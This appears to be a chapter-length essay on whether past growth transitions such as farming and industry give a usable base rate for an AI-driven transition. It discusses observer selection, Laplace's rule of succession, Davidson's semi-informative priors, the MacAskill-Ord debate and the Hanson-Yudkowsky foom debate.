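Forecasters cannot get a base rate for great transitions from the history of life. Five transitions in 4.5 billion years averages one every 900 million years, but observers, who arise only on planets that complete the sequence, would find much the same record even if only four planets in a billion ever did. Citing the origin of life as a precedent for AI therefore shows that such a change is possible, but not that such changes are frequent.

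Observer selection bias is strongest for transitions that observers needed in order to exist. It is weaker for farming and industry, because foragers could also wonder about the future, although only a society with archives and statistics could compile growth records. It does not apply to a second occurrence of the same transition, because observers need only one.

To see how much evidence a second origin provides, suppose hypothetically that a transition happens an average of either 0.01 or 5 times per planet. Among planets where it has happened at least once, it happens again on 0.5% if it is rare and on 97% if it is common. Finding a second origin therefore multiplies the odds that the transition is common by almost 200. Finding only one multiplies the odds that it is rare by about 30, but only if other origins would have survived and left evidence, which Mills and colleagues doubt for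 the oldest transitions.

Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and multicellular bodies more than 40 times, so neither was a fluke. The separate origins of farming suggest that it was not a fluke either, but they are evidence only of what happens once the preconditions exist. Likewise, the many origins of multicellular life do not show how hard it was to evolve the complex cells that most of these bodies are made of.

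### The rapid evolution of human intelligence

Brain size in the human line has about tripled since it split from that of chimpanzees roughly seven million years ago. In a 2013 paper on the returns to intelligence, Yudkowsky treated this as evidence that improvements in intelligence did not become drastically harder as brains grew. He also discussed whether anthropic bias (the observer selection effect) could make the record misleading.

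The selection effect does not explain well why modern humans evolved so quickly from an ape-like ancestor. Complex life probably has about another billion years on Earth, so observers would still have appeared in time if this evolution had been ten times slower. Hard steps also don't usually come in quick succession. In the example of five hard steps, the chance that a particular step follows the previous one within seven million years is less than 1%, and a series of them in that time would be far less likely. The stages between an ape-like ancestor and modern humans were therefore probably not hard steps in Carter's sense.

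The start of the climb to human intelligence may still have been a rare accident. Animals existed for more than 500 million years before one lineage developed language and advanced technology, and we would not be here if none had. Carter suggested that the last breakthrough in brain development was a hard step. A rare trigger that made further improvement easy would fit both the long delay and the speed of what followed.

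Our own lineage may also give an exaggerated impression of how fast intelligence usually evolves. If several lineages were slowly becoming more intelligent, the first to ask about its own evolution would probably be one that had evolved unusually fast. Humans may then have prevented other lineages from catching up, as some researchers think they did with the Neanderthals.

Other animals provide evidence without this bias, because our existence did not depend on their intelligence. Crows use tools, and so do octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny worm. Their abilities suggest that evolution can produce moderate intelligence by several routes. None of these animals developed language or advanced technology, so they provide little evidence about how likely those later steps were.

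## How much probability can a handful of transitions support?

Farming and industry are the transitions that observer selection distorts least, so forecasters can count them with the fewest reservations. If these two cases were the only evidence, a forecaster would estimate the chance of a third transition in the next hundred years by dividing two by the length of the record. The answer could be less than one in a thousand or more than one in three, depending on the unit the forecaster uses to measure that length.

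### Choosing the clock

The estimates here assume that transitions happen at random, at a steady average rate per unit of whatever the clock counts, and that the same rate still applies today. If the expected number of transitions in the next century is *m*, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*).

The most obvious way to estimate the chance of another transition is to count past transitions per century. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so two transitions, farming and industry, in 3,000 centuries give a chance of 0.07% per century. If the record covers only the 12,000 years since farming began, the chance is 1.7%. But farming arguably should not count in that case, because a record that starts with farming is bound to include it. Counting industry alone lowers the chance to 0.8%.

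Another way to measure time is to count doublings of world output. Hanson counted nine in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and, without the adjustment for new kinds of goods, eight in the industrial era by 2008. There has been roughly one more since. The last 12,000 years therefore contain about 16 doublings and two transitions, or one transition per eight doublings. At 3% growth the economy doubles 4.3 times in a century, so the expected number of transitions is 4.3/8, or 0.53, and the chance of at least one is 41%.

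| Record begins | Transitions counted | Centuries | Chance by calendar | Doublings | Chance by doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million years ago | 2 | 20,000 | 0.01% | 25 | 29% |
| 300,000 years ago | 2 | 3,000 | 0.07% | 17 | 39% |
| 12,000 years ago | 2 | 120 | 1.7% | 16 | 41% |
| 12,000 years ago, without farming | 1 | 120 | 0.8% | 16 | 23% |

The start date of the record greatly affects the estimate if we measure time in centuries, but has little effect if we measure it in doublings of output, because foragers' output hardly grew. The choice between centuries and doublings matters more than the start date. With a record starting 300,000 years ago, switching from centuries to doublings makes the estimated probability of a third transition almost 600 times as high.

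The doubling clock also depends on a forecast of ordinary growth. If the economy grows at 2% a year instead of 3%, the 41% probability falls to 30%. At 1% it falls to 16%, and if growth stops, the clock adds no further probability.

History can also be measured in units other than years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment on William MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), prefers to count human lives. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so Ord treats the next century as a twentieth of human history. Two transitions in that history would make the chance of another over that century about 10%. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, counts technological progress. If two transformative events have happened so far, he estimates a chance of about 1 in 130 per year at the modern pace of progress,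 or 54% over a century.

Choosing a clock means guessing what causes transitions. Counting years suits asteroid impacts, which don't depend on what people do. Counting lives makes sense if every person has the same small chance of starting something new, and counting doublings makes sense if growth creates the conditions for the next transition.

The timing of past transitions helps somewhat in choosing between the estimates. If two transitions were equally likely to fall anywhere in the last 300,000 years, the chance that both would fall in the last 12,000 would be 0.04², or 0.16%. On the doubling clock, the chance is over 80%, because nearly all the doublings happened in that period. This is good evidence against the 0.07% estimate. It is weaker evidence for the 41% estimate, because forecasters devised the doubling clock after seeing when the transitions happened, and because any clock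 that runs faster in recent millennia would pass the same test. The end of the ice age could also explain why farming came so late, without the doubling clock.

### What two events leave open

Even a forecaster who is sure which clock to use can estimate the rate only roughly from two events. If the true average were 0.36 transitions per 12,000 years, a record of that length would still have a 5% chance of containing two or more. If the average were 6.3, it would have a 5% chance of containing two or fewer. The data are therefore compatible with rates from about a sixth of the estimate to three times it. On the calendar clock since farming, that range gives a 0.3% to 5% chance of a transition per century, while on the doubling clock it gives 9% to 81%.

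The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a standard way to estimate a chance from so little evidence, called the rule of succession. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. Laplace treated every possible daily chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset, and got (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). More generally, after *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

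(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before taking the average. With two transitions in 120 centuries, it gives a probability of 3/122, or about 2.5%, per century. With two in 3,000 centuries, it gives about 0.1%. Both estimates are about 50% higher than the plain averages because the imaginary success raises the count from two to three.

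The rule behaves worse when the event has never happened. Davidson applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Given 64 years of failure from the field's founding in 1956 to 2020, the rule puts the chance of AGI at 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036. But in 1956, with one-year trials, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, which should not affect the forecast. It would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

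As the trials get shorter, the rule approaches a simpler formula. If an event has not happened during a wait of length *T*, the chance that it happens within a further time *t* is

*t* / (*t* + *T*)

Someone who has waited ten years should give even odds that the event happens in the next ten. The formula no longer depends on the length of a trial, but it does depend on when the wait began. If the wait for another transition began with industry in 1800, the chance of one in the next century is 31%. If it began in 1600, the chance is 19%. For a kind of change that has never happened in the 12,000 years since farming began, the chance is 0.8%. At the start of a wait, when *T* is zero, the formula makes the event certain to happen at once, which is absurd. The formula is more useful for working out how quickly the probability should fall during a long wait than for setting its initial level.

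### The argument from ignorance

Davidson's report on explosive growth uses estimates in which the world economy first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, faster than 0.3% around 1400, and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. Growth has risen tenfold twice. Davidson argues that anyone who doesn't understand why it rose should not rule out another rise, and that 120 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies is too short a record to rule one out. He calls this attitude the "ignorance story". Someone who holds it would not be confident either way about explosive growth by 2100.

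He is right that 120 years is too short. If breaks in the growth rate come once every 6,000 years on average, the chance of 120 years without one is 98%. If they come once every 200 years, it is still 55%. Because 120 years without a break is less than twice as likely on the first assumption as on the second, it barely helps us choose between them.

But we also don't know which direction the next break will take. After 120 years of steady growth, the formula *t*/(*t* + *T*) gives a 40% chance that it ends within the next 80 years. Part of that 40% belongs to slower growth, which Davidson also considers highly plausible, and part to modest accelerations. We need some basis other than our ignorance to decide how much to leave for a tenfold rise.

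The argument is a stronger objection to very small probabilities. Davidson describes a survey in which every expert was at least 90% sure that world income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. On a bell curve fitted to those answers, 30% growth is about 25 standard deviations away and practically impossible. But the experts were shown growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and were never asked about explosive growth, so the tiny probability comes from the shape of the curve rather than from an estimate they gave.

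### Adding a little information

Davidson's report on AI timelines tries to improve Laplace's rule by giving it a more sensible starting point. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort researchers put into AI each year and that they have not yet built AGI. He calls the resulting forecast a semi-informative prior.

Instead of a 50% chance of success in the first year, the forecaster chooses a chance of 1/*N*, based on similar cases. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year is

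1 / (*N* + *n*)

if the forecaster keeps Laplace's single imaginary success. Davidson took *N* from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious research fields | 11 successes, after a median of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Ten candidates, of which he expects less than half of one per decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 |
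| Developments that transformed work and society | Two so far | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The share that mathematicians had solved per year | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak. The 11 successes, for instance, come from a list of fields that succeeded, and he could adjust for that only by judgment. He settled on a starting yearly chance of 1/300. After 64 years of failure, the yearly chance falls to 1/364, and the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4%.

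Here too, the estimate depends on what is counted. When Davidson counted growth in the number of AI researchers instead of years, his estimate rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted growth in the computing power used to train the largest systems, it was 15%. He then averaged the versions, choosing the weights by intuition and putting 10% on AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100.

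The start date causes the same trouble here as it does for transitions. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%, even with a generous first-year chance of 1/100. If each ancient year is instead weighted by its economic growth, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 220 modern years, and the chance is 4%.

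A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that no clear event counts as the "first trial" and that nobody could give it a sensible probability. Davidson's report anticipates part of this objection, arguing that one can drop the separate trials and treat the formula as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI requires. This removes the need to identify a first trial, but a forecaster must still choose *N*, which affects the result more than anything else in the model. The 4% estimate falls to 1.5% if *N* is 1,000 and rises to 12% if *N* is 50.

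The method's most reliable result is that 64 years without success cannot, on their own, justify giving AGI a very low chance. If *N* is 300, those years lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who gave AGI a very low chance in 2020 must therefore have expected from the outset that it would take many centuries. The model deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are, so its 8% was a starting point for 2021, which forecasters would adjust using everything they knew about AI itself.

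### Would it be a coincidence to live at a special time?

The best-known argument for a very low prior is about influence. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) measures people's influence by the good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing it. He then considers the claim that, in a civilisation that eventually spreads to the stars, people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live.

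MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives. Before looking at any evidence, a Scot should put the chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. By the same reasoning, if 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential people ever is one in 100 million.

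Strong enough evidence can overcome a low starting probability. The Bayes factor measures that strength as how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about 3. The arguments that this century is decisive are informal and concern events that have not happened, so MacAskill doubts that they could be millions of times stronger than the evidence from such a trial.

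He adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally improbable, but someone who deals all the suits in perfect sequence should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Likewise, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect their reasoning, since recent events are vivid and people like to think their own causes matter.

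Ord replied that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, and that MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. Some events, such as human extinction or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can happen only once and prevent later events from mattering. Early centuries are therefore more likely than late ones to contain the decisive event, so the prior should fall over time. If Laplace's rule applies and *Homo sapiens* has gone 2,000 centuries without such an event, the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 2,000. If time is measured in human lives instead of centuries, as Ord prefers, the chance is about 1 in 20. A variant of the rule that puts more weight on very high and very low rates halves both figures.

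MacAskill made several objections, some of them persuasive. The rule's answer depends on whether we start counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the first civilisations. The rule also gives strange results when applied to other superlatives. The first person ever born would have to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person who would ever live, even knowing that billions were to follow. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where one event rules out later ones, or where nobody knows how many people will follow. He also conceded that his prior, counted in centuries, gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened by now.

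MacAskill's prior also fits the past badly. Another commenter pointed out that it would have given very low odds to people reaching the Moon so early in their history, or to farming leading to the modern world within 10,000 years. Someone else replied that Ord's prior would have made it surprising that these things took so long. Ord's most effective criticism is that MacAskill's reasoning nearly rules out extinction this century before anyone has looked at the risks. Extinction would make this century extremely influential, and MacAskill's prior puts the chance of that at one in 100 million.

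The claim that there will be a third growth transition is also much weaker than the one MacAskill disputes, that people alive today are the most influential in history. The industrial revolution happened, but it doesn't follow that people alive in 1800 were the most influential. If many transitions are still to come, living through one would be no great coincidence. His tiny prior therefore has little bearing on the chance of faster growth, though his warning about vivid recent events applies to both claims.

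### Who has to prove what?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) demands strong evidence for the narrower claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He holds that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. He therefore thinks it is not enough to show that such growth is possible or that a few considerations favour it.

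Thorstad argues against a very strong claim about growth. In one model he discusses, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He objects that fast growth often levels off, as population growth did, and that new ideas get harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. These are good reasons to doubt that growth would keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, but weaker reasons to doubt a single rise in economic growth from 3% to 30%, which would still count as a transition.

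Under Thorstad's definition, the demand for extraordinary evidence follows from the ordinary rules of probability, and the dispute is about whether the prior is low. For a third transition, that depends on how time is measured. The table shows how strong further evidence would have to be to bring a forecaster's probability to 10%.

| Clock | Starting chance per century | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
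|---|---|---|
| Calendar, last 300,000 years | 0.07% | About 170 in favour |
| Calendar, last 12,000 years | 1.7% | About 7 in favour |
| Human lives | 10% | None |
| Doublings, last 12,000 years | 41% | About 6 against |

People who count time in years can reasonably ask for proof from those who expect rapid change, but people who count it in doublings can just as reasonably ask why the past pattern should have stopped. Falling birth rates are one possible reason.

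In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, examined the burden of proof by trying to work out why a forecast can feel "too wild". He suggested that people who feel this way usually have in mind a simple way of looking at the question that makes the forecast very unlikely. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain why this company differs from the many others that failed.

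Karnofsky applied this to his own claim that the present century could be the most important ever. People have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million. But he thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next 10,000 years, which averages about 1 in 1,000 per century. His estimate for this century was 15% to 30%, so he accepted that he still needed evidence to justify a roughly hundredfold increase.

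MacAskill comes close to this figure when he considers what he finds the strongest opposing argument, that growth today is unusually fast. He says that anyone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to our living in the most influential 10,000 years. That 10% is also 1 in 1,000 per century if spread evenly.

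The argument about fast growth rests on a calculation in Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become 3 × 10^70 times as large. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Some readers objected that people might keep improving the quality of life without using more materials, and Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Such improvements would certainly allow more growth, but it is hard to believe that they could allow that much.

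Present growth is therefore almost certainly a brief phase in a long history, and forecasters should not treat it as the natural state of the world. The calculation barely constrains when the phase will end. If it were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this century would be 1.2%. As Karnofsky says, it could also end in stagnation or collapse, so the chance of it ending in faster growth would be only part of that 1.2%.

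### Some change, or one named in advance?

The transitions to farming and industry are evidence about how often a transition of any kind happens. Nobody predicted either of them, and a forecaster in 1700 who had correctly given a 2% chance to a new era of growth would have had no reason to assign the whole 2% to coal and steam. The chance of a specific change named in advance must be lower than the chance that some transition happens, unless that change is the only possible cause of one. Davidson uses his figure of 1 in 130 per year in this way, as a ceiling on the chance of AGI.

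A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that Davidson's method should work equally well for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If ten such technologies each had an independent 8% chance of arriving by 2036, the chance of at least one arriving would be 57%, and adding enough others would make it nearly certain. Davidson included his class of technologies under development in 2020 to guard against such totals.

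MacAskill raised the same problem against Ord. Laplace's rule gives equal chances to a lock-in of some set of values, a lock-in of fascist values and a lock-in of Kantian values, although the first includes the other two. With a long enough list of specific values, the chance of some lock-in this century approaches 100%. Ord agreed that each event needs its own starting estimate, such as the time within which one would give it an even chance. That estimate has to come from knowledge of the particular case, and the rule is only a way to lower it as time passes without the event.

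Almost every century contains something unprecedented, so a vague forecast of "some unprecedented change" can hardly fail unless the forecaster says beforehand what would count, such as world economic growth above 30% a year.

If the threshold for what counts as a transition is fixed, estimates based on past transitions and estimates based on evidence about AI constrain each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a third transition of any kind this century and attributes half of that chance, or 5%, to AI. If evidence about AI later persuades the forecaster that the chance of an AI-driven transition is 30%, the chance of any third transition must rise to at least 30%, even if the count of past transitions supported only 10%.

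## Which past events are proper precedents, and when does analogy fail?

Estimating the chance of a third transition from the farming and industrial revolutions assumes that the next great change would be the same kind of event. But a change driven by AI also resembles failed prophecies, ambitious inventions and the origin of life, and each comparison gives a different forecast.

### One event, many classes

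Every event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the trouble this can cause by supposing that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be correct, yet they would support opposite conclusions about whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should move there. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

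Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised choosing the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A doctor, for example, could look up what happened to English tuberculosis patients in Madeira. The advice fails for growth transitions because a narrow class, such as transitions that began in an industrial economy with computers, has no cases yet. To have any cases, forecasters must include the transition to farming, which began when there were only a few million foragers.

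Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises under all the main definitions of probability, including those that treat it as a frequency and those that treat it as a degree of belief. In his view, the basic kind of probability is conditional. There is a chance of benefiting from Madeira given that someone is English, and another given that they have tuberculosis, but no single chance underlies both. Likewise, 1.7% and 41% can both be correct probabilities of a third transition, the first given the number of centuries and the second given the number of doublings. Anyone acting on a forecast must still decide which condition to use.

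An insurer can choose a reference class by trial, sorting past customers by age, address or occupation to see which grouping best predicts next year's claims. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem in this way for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The next growth transition is an individual case, so on this argument these methods cannot settle which past events to compare it with.

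### Prophecies, growth eras or the origin of life?

Writers disagree widely about which past cases to compare with advanced AI. Taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, grouped the "singularity", a transformation of the world by machine intelligence, with beliefs in the coming of a new world. Taw put the success rate of such beliefs at zero and wanted to dismiss the singularity on that basis. Hanson groups advanced AI with the transitions that sped up growth. Yudkowsky would rather not use a reference class at all, but said which one he would choose if he had to.

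| Who | Reference class | Other members | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | Religious and other prophecies | It will not happen |
| Hanson | Sudden increases in the rate of growth | Farming, industry and earlier transitions | The whole economy speeds up |
| Yudkowsky, if made to choose | Great changes in how designs come about | The origin of life; the start of human design | A break far sharper than past trends suggest |

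Other LessWrong users suggested further reference classes. One proposed things that people had expected science never to achieve, such as flying machines. Another mockingly put taw's doubts in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which also have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky called this exercise "reference class tennis" because each side can always answer with another class. He added that whatever happened, some class would look right afterward. A sudden leap by one AI would resemble the origin of life, a speedup of the world economy would resemble the arrival of farming, and if nothing happened, the affair would resemble a failed prophecy.

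Taw's figure of zero is too low even if every prophecy so far has failed. After 100 failures, Laplace's rule gives the next prophecy a 1 in 102 chance of success, or about 1%. Taw's class is also the wrong one to use because it measures how badly people foresee transitions, whereas Hanson's is meant to measure how often they happen. Farming and industry each brought a new world that no prophet foretold, so several real transitions could occur even if every prophecy failed. The failures are a good reason to ignore a believer's confidence, but they do not refute an argument about growth or computing that doesn't depend on anyone's confidence.

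Taw also placed the singularity among predictions depending on technology that "isn't even remotely here", and gave those a tiny chance of coming true. That was a reasonable class for advanced AI at the time, but it no longer is. An event can leave a reference class as circumstances change, and the base rate for that class then no longer applies to it.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for everyday forecasts. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished. He compares each new essay to another ball drawn from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. The student, the habits and the distractions are much the same each time, so even someone who doesn't know how these causes work can expect a similar result.

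Yudkowsky holds that the outside view works when the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. This test alone is too weak, because when the past cases are as different as farming and industry, almost any new case would pass. The past cases must also resemble one another in whatever produced the outcome.

### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reproduces an argument that Hanson and Yudkowsky had on a blog in 2008. Hanson says they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that long-term historical trends were suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so".

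Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI, written by programmers, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson did expect a much faster era of growth, but he gave this scenario a low probability because he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

Hanson began by imagining a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and becomes able to dominate most industries. His precedent was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people make better tools. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without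 having become unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". A mouse helps an engineer work a little faster but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking. This difference matters because the strength of a feedback loop determines how far it can go, so Yudkowsky needs evidence about how strong the loop is in AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) points out that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate the world, so the existence of a loop is, on its own, weak evidence that it will do so.

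Hanson also denied that his comparisons were superficial. Any comparison ignores some details, he said, but a good one keeps those that matter for its purpose. A hammer resembles a mask to someone decorating a wall, who cares about colour and texture, while someone carrying it in a tool kit cares about its weight and volume. To compare advanced AI with farming and industry, he used concepts from the economics of growth and innovation, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. Yudkowsky's main concept was "optimization", meaning the power to find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had largely worked out his concepts for himself and that few others had tested them.

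Yudkowsky replied that people know which features of a hammer matter because they picture what will happen to it. A thin pin ten feet long has little weight and volume, but it will not fit in a tool kit, and anyone who imagines packing it sees that shape matters too. He argued that Hanson had to reason about causes before he could group AI with farming, so the outside view already contained an inside view.

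Yudkowsky is right about this, but that does not show that his own reference class is better. Economists tested their concepts on economies in which people did nearly all the thinking, so decades of success do not guarantee that they will work when machines do the thinking. Yudkowsky's concepts had no comparable record of success anywhere.

### When the causes change

During the debate, Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds and recommended a different method for each.

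| Problem | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Every part behaves predictably | The path of the first Moon rocket | Calculate the result from the parts |
| Many past cases have similar causes | When a student will finish an essay | Use the record of past cases |
| The causes themselves have changed | Machines that design better machines | Reason about causes, and draw only rough conclusions that the evidence strongly favours |

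His main warning concerns the third kind. When he wrote, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, had held for decades. Human engineers produced those doublings, and they thought at the same speed throughout. He argued that if minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, nobody should expect the doublings to keep their old pace. Extending the trend unchanged assumes that the engineers' speed makes no difference.

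A reader objected that engineers had been using ever faster computers to design chips, but that this had only kept the doublings on schedule, because each generation of chips was harder to design. More thinking therefore need not bring faster progress if the problems also get harder. But people were still doing the slowest parts of the work, so we can't tell from this record what would happen if machines did everything.

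The first self-sustaining nuclear reaction shows that someone who understands the causes can correctly predict something that has never happened. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in six-inch steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Someone who relied on that record would have expected the count to level off again. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

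In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses Fermi's nuclear pile to show how much can depend on a small difference. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction grew slowly because it needed them to keep going. If each neutron had led to an average of 1.0006 new ones without counting the late ones, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could foresee this danger from his knowledge of uranium, but no one could have foreseen it from the earlier readings alone.

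Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium, so he expects to predict only the direction of change, such as that progress should speed up. This limit is sensible, but it makes his odds hard to justify, because rough conclusions cannot easily show that the chance of one AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful is 10% rather than 2%. He also struggled to think of a historical case in which extending a trend and reasoning loosely about causes had given opposite answers, so loose causal reasoning, the method he prefers for new problems, has no track record.

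### From apes to humans

The most popular precedent for a sudden leap in AI is the difference between humans and other apes. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by only about 1% where they can be lined up, and the human brain is about three times as large. Yet there are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on what people do. If a small biological change made such a large difference in power, a small improvement in an AI might do the same.

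AI Impacts answers that natural selection favoured animals for surviving and getting on well with their group, not for the abilities that make humans powerful, such as doing physics. By that standard, early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives. Similarly, if a school starts swimming lessons after ten years without any, its pupils will suddenly swim much better, but this doesn't mean that people learn to swim all at once.

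AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at useful abilities, so they should be able to build weak versions before strong ones. AI Impacts infers that a designer who wanted human-like success could make something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a person but somewhat less capable. Paul Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the dispute from Hanson according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, has made a similar argument. This is a good reason to expect steady progress in abilities that developers measure and work on, but it is less reassuring about abilities that nobody is testing, which could improve greatly before anyone noticed.

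The timing of human success also weakens the analogy. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but only about 4 million people were alive when farming began. The population has since grown about 2,000-fold without any increase in brain size. Most of our power over other apes therefore came long after the biological change, as people accumulated knowledge and passed it on. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success more to this group intelligence than to being much cleverer as individuals.

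But chimpanzees would probably not have built cities if given the same 300,000 years. Some change in our ancestors allowed knowledge to accumulate, though the results took a long time to appear. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a small change can make a very large one possible, but not that the large one follows immediately.

AI systems can copy what they have learned in moments, while people have to teach each new generation, so the delay could be much shorter for AI. But humans became powerful by gaining access to accumulated knowledge, and AI systems already have that access because developers train them on much of what people have written. A second leap of the same kind would have to come from something else.

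Some people treat brain size as the precedent and expect an AI to leap ahead when it gets more computing power. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time an AI reached human level. A leap would then require another sudden change, such as a new algorithm that made much better use of the same hardware.

Yudkowsky's argument from brain size, mentioned earlier, is more modest and rests on timing. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the ape-like *Australopithecus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is evidence against the idea that intelligence soon reaches a limit, but it gives little evidence of how fast an AI would improve, because what is difficult for programmers may be quite different from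 what is difficult for natural selection.

AI Impacts considers the ape analogy weak, but says it would be stronger if individual humans were found to be radically better than apes at some mental ability that evolution was favouring, even indirectly. Evidence that this individual ability, rather than the sharing of inventions, explains most of human success would also strengthen it.

### What a good analogy needs

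Two things can have a lot in common and still make a weak analogy. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that Mars might support life because, like Earth, it orbits the Sun, has moons, turns on its axis and is subject to gravity. These similarities are real, but they do not explain why Earth has life.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter requirements for analogies in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, two of them are that the shared features must be causally related to the predicted feature, and that the two cases must have no known difference in the essential causes. Scientists once developed the theory of heat by treating heat as a fluid. Central to how fluids behave is that their total amount stays the same as they flow, so the analogy failed by Hesse's standard when scientists found that heat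 is not conserved.

Hesse's requirement of a known cause may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted, correctly, that it would also attract lightning, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. But Franklin treated the analogy as a reason to do an experiment, and forecasters cannot test analogies about the next century that way.

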